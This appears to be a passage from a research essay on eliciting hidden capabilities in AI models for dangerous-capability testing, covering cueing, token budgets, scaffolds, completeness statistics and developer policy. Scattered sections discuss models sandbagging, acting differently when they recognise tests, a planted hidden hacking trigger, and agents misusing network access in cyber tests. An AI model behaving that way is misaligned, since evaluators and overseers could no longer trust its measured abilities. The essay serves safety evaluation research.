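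In theory, EDL handles partial storage fairly well. If a model already knows 45 of the 50 pieces in the earlier example, it can absorb at most 10 more bits, rather than 100. But the measure weights each piece by how often it comes up. Suppose a model knows everything about making some weapon except one critical step, which accounts for one label in a hundred. Learning that step lowers the loss on those labels by 2 bits but the average loss by only 0.02. Judging by the total, training would seem to have merely revealed a capability when it had in fact taught the missing step, so testers should score critical steps separately.

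Answer format causes a different confusion. A model that already has the answers may still need to learn to write "The answer is X", and this learning counts toward the total. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the text that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand, for instance with worked examples in the prompt. For a tester who only wants to find out what the model can do, a gain from format is a real finding, since learning a format doesn't supply the answers and the model must already have had them. Yoon's model, for example, recovered names after training on little more than a form of question. The exception is a test that a model can pass by guessing, where learning the format raises the score only to chance.

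### When a user could teach the missing part

A user who can fine-tune a model may not care whether it already had a capability. If a few public examples and a little compute are enough to produce the capability, an evaluator concerned with misuse should treat it as present.

How hard fine-tuning data is to get depends on what it contains as well as how much of it there is. One bit of information that only a handful of specialists know may be harder for an attacker to get than a million bits from public textbooks. If the examples that raise a model's score contain the secret of making a toxin, anyone able to assemble them already has the secret, and the model's later success adds little to the danger. The result is more worrying if the examples are harmless, or if the model goes on to solve dangerous problems that they didn't cover. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound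 risk?* describes bounding what people could get out of a model as a comparison of labor and skills. By that standard, an evaluator should ask who could produce the training examples and how long it would take them.

Whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or taught it matters more when the developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning. Users then can't obtain a capability that requires training, but they may still be able to elicit one the model already has with a good prompt. The distinction also matters for a model acting against its developer's wishes, because it can use capabilities already in its weights but may have no way to get the training it would need for others.

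When a model passes only after fine-tuning, the evaluator can fine-tune an older model that is already in public use on the same examples. If the older model improves just as much, releasing the new one gives an attacker who has those examples little that they couldn't already get.

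## From recalling facts to carrying out tasks

Most of the evidence so far concerns words, names and single facts, but most dangerous capabilities are skills that a model exercises over many steps. According to Chauvet's *Memory GAPS* (2024), Tulving distinguished knowledge that people can express in language from skills that show only in behavior, such as riding a bicycle. Encoding specificity and cue overload come from experiments on the first kind. The distinction is less sharp for a language model, which breaks into a network by writing commands, so the two principles may apply to more of a model's skills than of a person's.

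### How attention matches a cue

One reason to expect some carry-over is attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text while it computes the next token. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then does the following:

1. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token so far, which gives a score for how well they match.
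2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each token's value by that token's weight and adds up the results.

If *q* is the query, *kᵢ* the key of token *i*, and *d* the number of entries in a key, the weight of token *i* is

exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*) / [exp(*q*·*k*₁/√*d*) + exp(*q*·*k*₂/√*d*) + …].

This has the same form as the ratio rule for human recall, and it produces a kind of cue overload. If one token's scaled score is 3 and two others score 1, the first token gets 79% of the weight. If nine others score 1, the first token gets only 45%. But attention blends the values instead of picking one, and a model does this many times, both in parallel and in sequence, so a lower weight in one place doesn't necessarily mean worse recall.

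Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, interpret attention as a form of encoding specificity. In their account, the query carries the retrieval cue, the key is the index under which the model finds an item, and the value is the stored content. They tested this on open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts that had the same length and structure but different correct answers. They replaced one prompt's keys or values with the other's until the model had produced the first token of its answer.

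Swapping only the values made the models give the other prompt's answer between 50% and 90% of the time. Swapping both keys and values made them always give it, which is unsurprising because nearly everything the model takes from a prompt passes through the keys and values. Swapping only the keys rarely produced the other answer, but the models then got their own question right only 30–40% of the time. Dinh and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of the tongue, since the content is there but the match fails. They may be right, although almost any damage to the keys might lower accuracy.

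These keys and values come from the prompt, whereas dangerous knowledge is mostly in the weights. A second experiment is closer to that case. The models read 512 tokens from a well-known book and had to reproduce the next 40, which they had memorized in training. The researchers blocked attention to distinctive words, such as "dormouse" in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. In most of the models, this harmed recall more than blocking attention to the same number of random words. So distinctive words in a prompt seem to work as cues for text stored in the weights. But a test of encoding specificity has to vary how a model learned something, and neither experiment did. The reversed questions and Yoon's unlearned names are better evidence for encoding specificity.

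### Tulving's tests on a small model

Chauvet gave two of Tulving's memory tests to Mistral 7B. In the first test, the model got a list of 48 common words and then 32 cue words. Some cues were copies of listed words, some were strongly associated with one, some rhymed with one, and some were unrelated. The model had to say whether each cue was on the list or, in a separate recall task, name a listed word that went with it. In the immediate version, every question came with the list. In the delayed version, the list appeared only at the start of a long chat.

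| Cue in the recall task | People, immediate | People, delayed | Mistral 7B, immediate | Mistral 7B, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a listed word | 69 | 60 | 46 | 0 |
| Associated word | 54 | 37 | 49 | 40 |
| Rhyming word | 20 | 31 | 18 | 1 |
| Unrelated word | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The numbers are percentages of cues that led to a word from the list. Chauvet suggests that associations from training overwhelmed the model's memory of the list. A simpler possibility is that the model could no longer see the list. In the delayed recognition task, it accepted 46% of the listed words and 41–50% of the others, so it could not tell them apart. When asked which word came first, second and so on, it answered from some other list, in one case a list of fruits. A model with no list would still get many associated cues right, because those cues bring the target to mind anyway. Running the test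 without ever showing the list would have measured how many.

The instructions may also explain why no words were copied. The task was to name a word strongly associated with the cue, so a model that followed the instructions would not simply repeat it.

The second experiment, reported in *Memory Traces* (Chauvet, 2024), comes closer to testing encoding specificity. The same model studied 16 words, each paired with either an associated word or a rhyme, and then got a new associated cue and a new rhyming cue for each. Associated cues worked 49% of the time after study with an associated word and 38% after study with a rhyme. For rhyming cues, the figures were 11% and 14%, respectively. Both kinds of cue worked better when the study word was of the same kind, as the principle predicts, but the differences are small and rest on 16 words. People did about equally well with rhyming cues after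 either kind of study (45% and 43%).

The analysis also assumes that a failed cue leaves the memory as it was. The model's results departed from this assumption by 8 percentage points for words studied with an associate and 17 for words studied with a rhyme. One likely reason is that failed attempts stayed in the chat, where they could influence the next answer. These were reasonable first probes, but they don't show whether larger models behave the same way, and they didn't test knowledge from training or skills.

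### More tokens and more attempts

A model can fail a long task because it lacks resources or because it lacks a cue. A calculator, a second attempt or a larger token allowance can raise the score even if retrieval does not improve. In practice, cues and resources can be hard to separate. An error message from a tool may remind the model of a technique, and the factual questions showed that reasoning supplies both extra computation and cues.

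In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of resources on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They raised token budgets far above the usual limits and let the models submit unlimited answers.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Extended budget, tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
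| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Gains are measured in points. They overlap because giving more answers also uses more tokens. The FrontierMath figure is rough, since the test had only 12 problems. Repeated answers earned credit if any of them was right, so the scores overstate the benefit to a user who can't tell which answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't.

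Even when the models learned that an answer was wrong, 86% to 99% of failed runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (calculated from the paper's figures) stopped because the model kept giving much the same answer. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share of failed runs, 39%, ran out of tokens. A model that keeps repeating an answer probably needs a new cue, if it has the knowledge at all, and a larger token budget is unlikely to help.

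Larger token budgets improve performance much more on cyber tasks. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models tested, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

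AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the company Irregular, reports that about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so gaining another 5 points would mean doubling the budget to 100 million tokens. This is still cheap, as an average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10.

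Averages like these hide how single tasks behave. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. The average rises smoothly because different tasks become solvable at different budgets. Ten attempts that each stop at a tenth of the necessary length may therefore all fail, and the repeated failures add almost no evidence that the model lacks the skill. McFadyen's results are consistent with this. Splitting one large budget into ten separate runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%.

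Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a long software project takes more tokens than a short one, even for a model that makes no mistakes, because there is more to write. When a token budget cuts such a run short, the failure has nothing to do with retrieval.

Larger token budgets don't always raise scores. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon on software tasks barely changed. This agrees with the flat result on SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget was already large. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit. A common approach is to raise the budget until the score levels off, but METR (2026) points out that this gives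 no definite number if the score never levels off. On AISI's smaller cyber tasks, the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens.

### Tools and supporting software

Scaffolds, the software around a model, have a less consistent effect. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on a set of general-assistant tasks, such as finding something on the web and combining it with the contents of a file. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points on the harder tasks, while GPT-5.5's score never varied by more than about 6 points between scaffolds.

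The 28-point gap is hard to interpret. It leaves out runs that hit a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The scaffold that did worst also had a web browser where the other two had web search, so the tools may explain much of the difference. Starace also ran all the models with reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons might depend less on a scaffold that makes it plan.

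METR found no significant advantage for the two specialized coding scaffolds over its own simpler ones. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise reports that scaffolds differed by only 0 to 8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, but by up to 40 times in the tokens used per solved task. A wasteful scaffold could therefore make a capable model fail under a tight token cap.

Safety precautions can also take resources away from models. AISI had given models internet access in some cyber tests to match what an attacker would have. It tightened its controls after agents used that access to act against real people, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The tighter controls were necessary, but evaluators who restrict access should account for what an attacker could do with it.

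Readers often can't tell which resources a model had. *Frontier Lag* found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

### Where models differ from people

Memory researchers assume that a test changes the person who takes it, but a model's weights stay the same during a test, and a new conversation starts without the text of the last one. Chauvet's second experiment lost some of this advantage by trying both cues for a word in the same chat. Weights also don't decay over time, so a model doesn't forget between tests, although further training may overwrite something it learned.

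A tester can sample a model thousands of times and estimate how likely each answer is, whereas a person can attempt a question only a few times before practice and fatigue spoil the results. Testers with access to the weights can also read internal states, and they can retrain one copy while keeping another for comparison, which Ebbinghaus could not do when he relearned lists to study his own memory.

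The memory researchers had one advantage: they controlled what people learned, whereas an outside evaluator seldom knows which texts or exercises taught a model a skill.

Psychologists also assume that people in a word-list experiment are trying to remember, but evaluators can't assume that a model is trying to do well, because it may have learned to withhold its capabilities. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR states that its conclusions depend on assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

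Signs of being tested may act as a cue. An artificial network, a scoring rule or a notice about the remaining tokens could cause a model to withhold an ability, much as the indentation of a tool description switched Oak's hacking ability on and off. These signs could also raise a score. Developers train models on large numbers of automatically graded exercises, and if a model learned a skill there, encoding specificity would predict that it performs the skill best in a setting that resembles those exercises. A test could then overstate what the model does for an ordinary user.

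The evidence on whether models notice that they are being tested is mixed and partly anecdotal. METR saw GPT-5 end many fully automated runs by offering further help to a nonexistent user, and thought this meant the model had not recognized the test. But a model trained mostly on conversations might make such offers even if it had recognized the test. A better experiment would keep the task, tools and budget the same and vary only the signs of testing. None of the measurements of token budgets and scaffolds above did this, so they can't show how much those signs affected the scores.

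### Facts, procedures and long tasks

The comparison with human memory works best for facts. Models can fail to produce facts they have stored, and the right cue often retrieves them. However, the mechanism is only loosely similar to that of human memory, and the recoverable share depends on how researchers count.

A procedure is partly a chain of facts in which each step can cue the next. If a procedure has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole procedure only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Better cues that raise each step to 99% would lift this to 82%, so small effects of wording on single facts could become large effects on procedures. But retries can have a similar effect without better cues. If the model notices each mistake and gets one independent second attempt, it will get each step right 99.75% of the time and complete the procedure 95%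 of the time.

Retries help much less when the model rarely gets one of the steps right. If it completes that step once in 10,000 attempts, it will nearly always fail the task, however reliable it is on the other 19. A cue for that step could turn near-certain failure into frequent success. If this simplified account is roughly right, cue dependence in long tasks should be concentrated in the few steps the model rarely gets right, and testers should look for it where runs get stuck.

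This also suggests that cues matter less for hacking than for biology. A model attacking a network gets quick feedback and can often find what it fails to recall by searching. A model advising on a laboratory procedure may get no feedback for days, so a step it fails to recall is likely to stay missing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two models that broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, although AISI had planted no route for them to find. They evidently didn't need a tester to hint at the right attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network. The other models' success shows that the task was possible, but not whether Sol lacked a necessary skill or had it and didn't use it.

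There is little direct evidence about how cues affect performance on long, dangerous tasks. Oak comes closest, but researchers had planted both its weakness and the cue that removed it. The budget studies varied resources but mostly kept the task description the same. A useful experiment would give one model the same long task under four conditions, with a small or large token budget and with or without a hint about the step where it usually gets stuck. If the large budget closed the gap between the hinted and unhinted runs, the hint would only have saved the model some searching. If the gap remained, and the hint had not leaked the answer, the model would have a dependence on the cue that more tokens could not fix.

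## When testing can be called complete

A tester who has varied the prompts, raised the token budget and tried fine-tuning without finding a capability still has to decide whether the tests were complete enough. Completeness is the probability that a set of tests would reveal a capability if the model had it. If the tests would reveal nine in ten capabilities of some kind in models that have them, their completeness is 90% and their miss rate is 10%.

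A completeness estimate means little unless the tester specifies which users it covers, what methods they can use, and how much time and money they have. A developer might estimate 95% completeness for someone with a biology degree who spends up to 50 hours with the public chat interface. The same tests could be far less complete for a well-funded group that has the model's weights and can fine-tune them.

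The statement should also cover the software around the model. In an experiment in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a model with only 1.2 billion weights worked inside software that included hand-written search patterns and exploits. It found all nine flaws that researchers had planted in a program. Without those patterns and exploits, it found none that a crash test could confirm. The paper also cites a benchmark on which the same model's pass rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the software around it.

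A claim about every possible cue would avoid these choices, but testing can't establish it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens.

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proves a related limit for a system that chooses between two actions. An evaluator takes *m* perfectly accurate measurements, then reconstructs how the system behaves across all its users' requests. In the worst case, the average error is half the share of use that falls outside the *m* most common requests. If the 100 most common requests make up 90% of use, 100 measurements leave an error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If requests are so varied that no single one makes up a measurable share, the error stays at 0.5 however many measurements the evaluator takes.

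This worst case is far too pessimistic for language models, because it allows behavior on one request to be unrelated to behavior on any other. A model that can add 212 and 391 can almost certainly add 213 and 391. But the theorem shows that tests alone never support a conclusion about untested requests. The evaluator also has to assume that those requests resemble the tested ones in some way, and should say how.

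### The dispute over permanent memory

Psychologists have argued about a human version of this problem. In 1980 Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus reported that most psychologists they surveyed believed people permanently store everything they learn, even if they can't always recall it. Supporters of this view pointed to memories that seemed to return under hypnosis or when surgeons stimulated the brain. Loftus and Loftus doubted that many of these memories were real. They also argued that a genuine recovery shows only that one memory survived, not that all do.

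Someone who believes that memories are stored permanently can explain any failure to remember by saying that nobody has found the right cue. No recall test could then count as evidence that a memory has been lost.

Someone who insists that a model has a hidden capability can give the same reply, but that reply is no reason to think the capability exists. A narrower claim is testable: "If this model could do the task, at least one of these twenty prompts would probably have shown it." Failure under all twenty is evidence against the capability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well supported the claim is.

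### What ten failures are worth

Let *p* be the probability, before any tests, that the model has stored the capability, and let *m* be the miss rate of the whole set of tests. If every test fails, the probability becomes

*p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*).

The formula assumes that a model without the capability always fails, so the tests must not leak the answer or allow lucky guesses.

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability and each cue has a 20% chance of revealing it. If ten cues work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. If the ten cues are paraphrases that succeed or fail together, the chance is still 80%, the same as with one cue.

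Some stored capabilities may also not respond to any cue the evaluator can think of. If half don't, and each cue has a 20% chance of eliciting a capability in the other half, ten independent cues would miss 55.4% of capabilities on average (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.107).

| Tests that all failed | Miss rate | Probability that the capability is stored |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 30 |
| Ten independent cues | 10.7 | 4.4 |
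| Ten paraphrases that succeed or fail together | 80 | 25.5 |
| Ten independent cues, with half of stored capabilities out of reach | 55.4 | 19.2 |

The numbers are percentages. If the cues are independent, seven more failures would bring the probability below 1%. If half of stored capabilities are out of reach of these cues, no number of failures could bring it below 17.6%, and the tester would need a new kind of cue to lower it further.

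The starting probability matters too. After ten independent failures, someone who began at 5% would be at 0.6%, while someone who began at 70% would still be at 20%. Evaluators can base the starting figure on what slightly weaker models can do. They should raise it as models improve, so a failure that was convincing for a model from two years ago may be much less convincing for its successor.

Testers can measure the miss rate rather than guess it, by running the whole set of tests on models with known hidden capabilities and counting how often all the tests miss. They do not need to assume that the cues are independent, because the count already reflects any tendency to fail together. If the tests reveal all of 30 known capabilities, testers can be about 95% confident that the miss rate for capabilities of that kind is below 10%. With a miss rate of 10%, finding nothing in a new model would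 lower the probability that it has such a capability from a starting value of 30% to about 4%. The measured miss rate may not apply to a capability that nobody planted, because researchers planted all the known ones.

### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Another approach is to check whether the tests still turn up anything new. *Control Processes in Remembering* (Koriat, 2000) describes two experiments on people in which they did. In one, from 1967, Tulving tested people's recall of the same list three times in a row. People recalled only about half of the words on all three tests, and they sometimes recalled a word on the second test that they had missed on the first. The average score can therefore stay the same while people recall new words, if they lose as many as they gain.

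In the other experiment, which Williams and Hollan published in 1981, people spent an hour a day trying to name their high school classmates from 4 to 19 years earlier. They were still producing new names after as much as ten hours spread over two weeks. Koriat concludes that the later names must have been in memory during the first hour.

These people's cues probably changed over the ten hours, because each thing they recalled could remind them of something else. Koriat quotes a man who was trying to remember the name of a street near his home. He thought of a friend called Elliott, then of Elliott's friend Emil Cellier, and then of Cellier's wife, Hilda, whose name was the one he wanted. A model that is asked the same question in a thousand fresh conversations cannot build on its earlier answers in this way.

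If late attempts keep producing new finds, there are probably more to come. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for counting animal species, puts a number on this. The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly

(number of things seen exactly once) / (total number of observations).

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 times for a way to attack some program, and 12 of the attacks it describes appear only once. The chance that the next answer contains a new attack is about 1.2%. If every attack had come up many times, the estimate would be zero. The estimate depends on the attacks seen only once because the tester nearly missed them, and probably did miss others like them.

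Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used an extension of this method to estimate how much language models know. They asked nine models 30,000 times each to name 20 mathematical theorems, and 3,000 times each to name 50 human diseases. They checked the names against reference works, merged duplicates, and counted how many items had appeared once, twice and so on. If *n*₁ items appeared once and *n*₂ appeared twice, the basic estimate of how many new items would appear in *t* times as many further answers is

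*n*₁*t* − *n*₂*t*² + *n*₃*t*³ − …

When *t* is large, this formula is very sensitive to chance. Li and colleagues set *t* to 100, so the formula multiplies the number of items seen twice by 10,000. They therefore used a smoothed version that gives less weight to the later terms. The table shows their results for theorems in five of the models.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named (%) |
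|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60 |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o's estimated total was higher because more of the theorems it named came up only rarely. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of what they know, but their own figures vary more widely. For theorems and diseases, the share ranged from 19% to 100% and was above half in 21 of 36 cases. For answering biomedical questions, it was only 10–15%.

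When the researchers hid part of the answers and used the method to estimate how many new theorems the hidden part contained, the estimates closely matched the real numbers. But they tested this only up to three times the size of the visible part, while the totals in the table assume a hundred times as many answers.

A bigger problem is that the totals only estimate what a model would eventually say in reply to one particular request. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less than a sixth of the estimate for Llama 3 3B, a far weaker model. Claude almost certainly knows more than 201 theorems, but it probably kept returning to the same famous ones when asked for a list. Clearer instructions, and asking for 20 theorems at a time instead of 10, raised both the number of theorems models named and the estimated total. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the method estimates accessibility with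 one cue rather than availability.

Work on forecasting rare behavior has a similar limit. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each of many prompts would produce a harmful reply. They measured how the highest probability grew as they added prompts, then extrapolated the trend to up to a thousand times as many. Li and colleagues also cite a method that uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to observe. Importance sampling draws the most relevant cases more often than they would naturally occur, then corrects for the oversampling.

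Such forecasts are useful to a developer who has tested thousands of typical requests and expects millions more, but they apply only to requests of the same kind. A biologist who catches fish with a coarse net can estimate how many new species further hauls will bring up, but learns nothing about fish small enough to slip through. Similarly, ten thousand attempts with the usual indentation would have shown no sign of Oak's hidden hacking ability.

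Testers could try applying Good–Turing estimation to kinds of cue instead of single answers. If each of the last five kinds had revealed something that the others missed, a sixth probably would too, which is a sensible reason to continue. If the last five had revealed nothing new, that would be weaker evidence that testing was complete, because testers think of the obvious kinds first, so the kinds they have tried are not a random sample of those that exist.

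### Clymer's argument for an upper bound

A developer who releases a model because it lacks a dangerous capability needs an upper limit on what the model will do. In 2025, Joshua Clymer described for Redwood Research what a developer would have to show to establish that limit through elicitation. He distinguishes the risk that people will get more out of a model than the testers did from the risk that the model will do more of its own accord once deployed.

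For people, the developer hires a team that is at least as capable as the likely attackers. For the model, Clymer considers two arguments. One relies on prompting a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to help with any request, including harmful ones:

1. The developer has listed the plausible ways in which the model might underperform. Examples are deliberate withholding, an aversion to harmful tasks, and imitating people when the model could do better.
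2. Helpful-only training has removed most of them.
3. The rest are unlikely in this model.

If the developer can't defend the last step, it can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and argue instead that:

1. Anything that makes the model underperform on the test also makes it underperform on the training tasks.
2. Training penalizes this underperformance.
3. The penalty is enough to remove it.

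If every step in either argument holds, a low score after elicitation means the model will do little harm of that kind in use. Clymer raises most of the objections himself.

Leaving out any way a model can underperform would undermine the whole argument, and Clymer doesn't present his list of examples as complete. The most obvious addition is failing to retrieve something for lack of the right cue. Helpful-only training does little about this, because a model that tries and fails to name Love and Money's bassist is already being as helpful as it can.

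Helpful-only training works best against underperformance that shows up on many kinds of task, as refusals do. A model that withheld its ability on only a few important tasks might never do so during the training. Clymer replies that a narrow weakness would stand out against the model's other abilities, while training would probably remove a broad one. But testers can spot a narrow weakness only if they know what score to expect. His example is a model manipulating its own internal states to fool a probe. Nobody knows how good a model should be at this, so a low score would not look suspicious.

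Clymer thought the models of the time were unlikely to withhold capabilities, since they seemed barely able to reason about deception. Evaluators have to make that judgment again for each new model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Whether fine-tuning reveals a hidden capability depends on the training tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, one of which is secretly cooperating with other models, and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model underperforms only on secret cooperation, and that task is assigned to testing, the training won't correct the underperformance. Training on tasks closer to the test tasks reduces this risk, but it may teach the model a skill it didn't already have. Clymer thinks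 even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, could learn to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain date.

Training may also fail to penalize underperformance. A model trained to copy human demonstrations learns to work as people do, which may not be how it works best. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent that learned to check as rarely as people do might score lower. And once a model is better than its graders at a task, the graders may not notice when it underperforms.

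Even a correct penalty may not stop a model from withholding. Withholding on one task in a thousand barely affects the average training loss, but that task may be the dangerous one. A model might also recognize that the demonstrations are not its own writing, imitate them during training, and go back to withholding when it generates its own answers. Clymer suggests making this harder by mixing human and model text irregularly within each demonstration.

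The claim that underperformance on the test also appears in training looks weakest, because it failed for Oak. Developers can check the procedure on models they have trained to underperform, but only up to a level of performance they have already seen. Clymer does not think companies need to resolve all of this in the near term, provided their simplifications are reasonable and easy to inspect. His argument is most useful as a list of claims that a developer should defend one by one, because an outsider cannot check a statement like "we tried hard to elicit the capability."

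### Lower bounds and sufficient effort

The contrary view, that no evaluation can provide an upper bound, is logically correct, because someone with a better prompt, better software or more computing power might always get a higher score.

Sometimes testers can't find an upper limit on a model's capabilities because their tasks are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities" of the model with these tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It drew on the trend across earlier models, information from Anthropic, and errors it saw the model make, such as focusing on the wrong measures of success.

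The reply to the contrary view is that a decision doesn't require certainty about every possible prompt. If the people who might misuse a model can't bring out a capability, an ideal prompt that could do so adds little to misuse risk. Clymer gives the example of a testing team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber the lone terrorists trying to use the model and be individually more skilled. The team doesn't need to be better than the world's researchers, because it can use their published methods as easily as the terrorists can.

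This argument is good when there are few attackers and the developer controls access, but weaker when many people use the model and share what they find. A team that makes 1,000 attempts will probably miss a dangerous answer that appears once in 10,000. If the public then makes a million attempts, somebody will almost certainly see that answer and can post the prompt that produced it. The team should therefore compare its effort with the combined effort of everyone whose discoveries could reach an attacker.

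The comparison can also go out of date when better software or fine-tuning methods appear after release, so Clymer recommends repeating the tests when they do. A developer can restrict access if a later test finds a dangerous capability, but only if it has kept the weights secure. If it has published them, its tests would have to cover everything people might invent for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Clymer thinks no testing team could anticipate all that the whole research community might come up with.

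Matching users' efforts also does not address the danger from the model itself. For that, the developer needs the harder argument about underperformance, or safeguards that would work even if the model were more capable than it seemed.

How complete testing must be depends on what is at stake. A 4.4% chance that a model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would be reason to delay a release, unless strong safeguards stood in the way, but the same chance that it can find a minor software flaw would not. Evaluators can help by reporting how much effort went into testing along with the result. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that it had ten business days of access, saw the model's reasoning, and ran only a small number of its own tests. Its assessment rested mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what METR already knew about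 earlier models.

### What laws and company policies require

The European Union's rules come close to requiring completeness relative to plausible users. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the safety and security requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimize the risk of understating a model's abilities or being deceived by it, and must match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Examples of such methods include prompts, tools, fine-tuning and adjustments to computing power.

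This is a sensible standard, but it specifies effort rather than results. A developer could use every method on the list and still have a miss rate of 50%. The requirement to match likely misusers comes closest to a measurable target, though it depends on who the developer thinks those misusers are. The institute's survey of eight developers' models gives examples of some of these methods in practice, including flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in biological and similar tests, counting a success if any of five attempts works.

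The code is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must show another way that they comply with the law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Under such a law, a vague promise about elicitation is harder to violate than a precise one.

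The same assessment scored twelve companies' frameworks on whether they justify their elicitation as thorough enough to match potential attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on how often they promise to repeat their evaluations, and seven scored that low on whether they account for improvements that others might make to a model after training. The scores are based only on what companies wrote in 2025, so a company may test more thoroughly than it promises.

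Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic's latest policy abandons its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, inconclusive tests have less automatic effect on what the company does next.

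### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. The reviewers, who work at METR, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to training meant to give the models good aims, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

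This relies heavily on the claim that the models lack certain abilities. A missed capability may do no harm if a safeguard is strong, but if limited ability is the main protection, the risk depends directly on the miss rate of the capability tests. Anthropic lists two further relevant limitations: abilities might change suddenly as models get larger, and models might recognize that they are being tested more often than the company believes.

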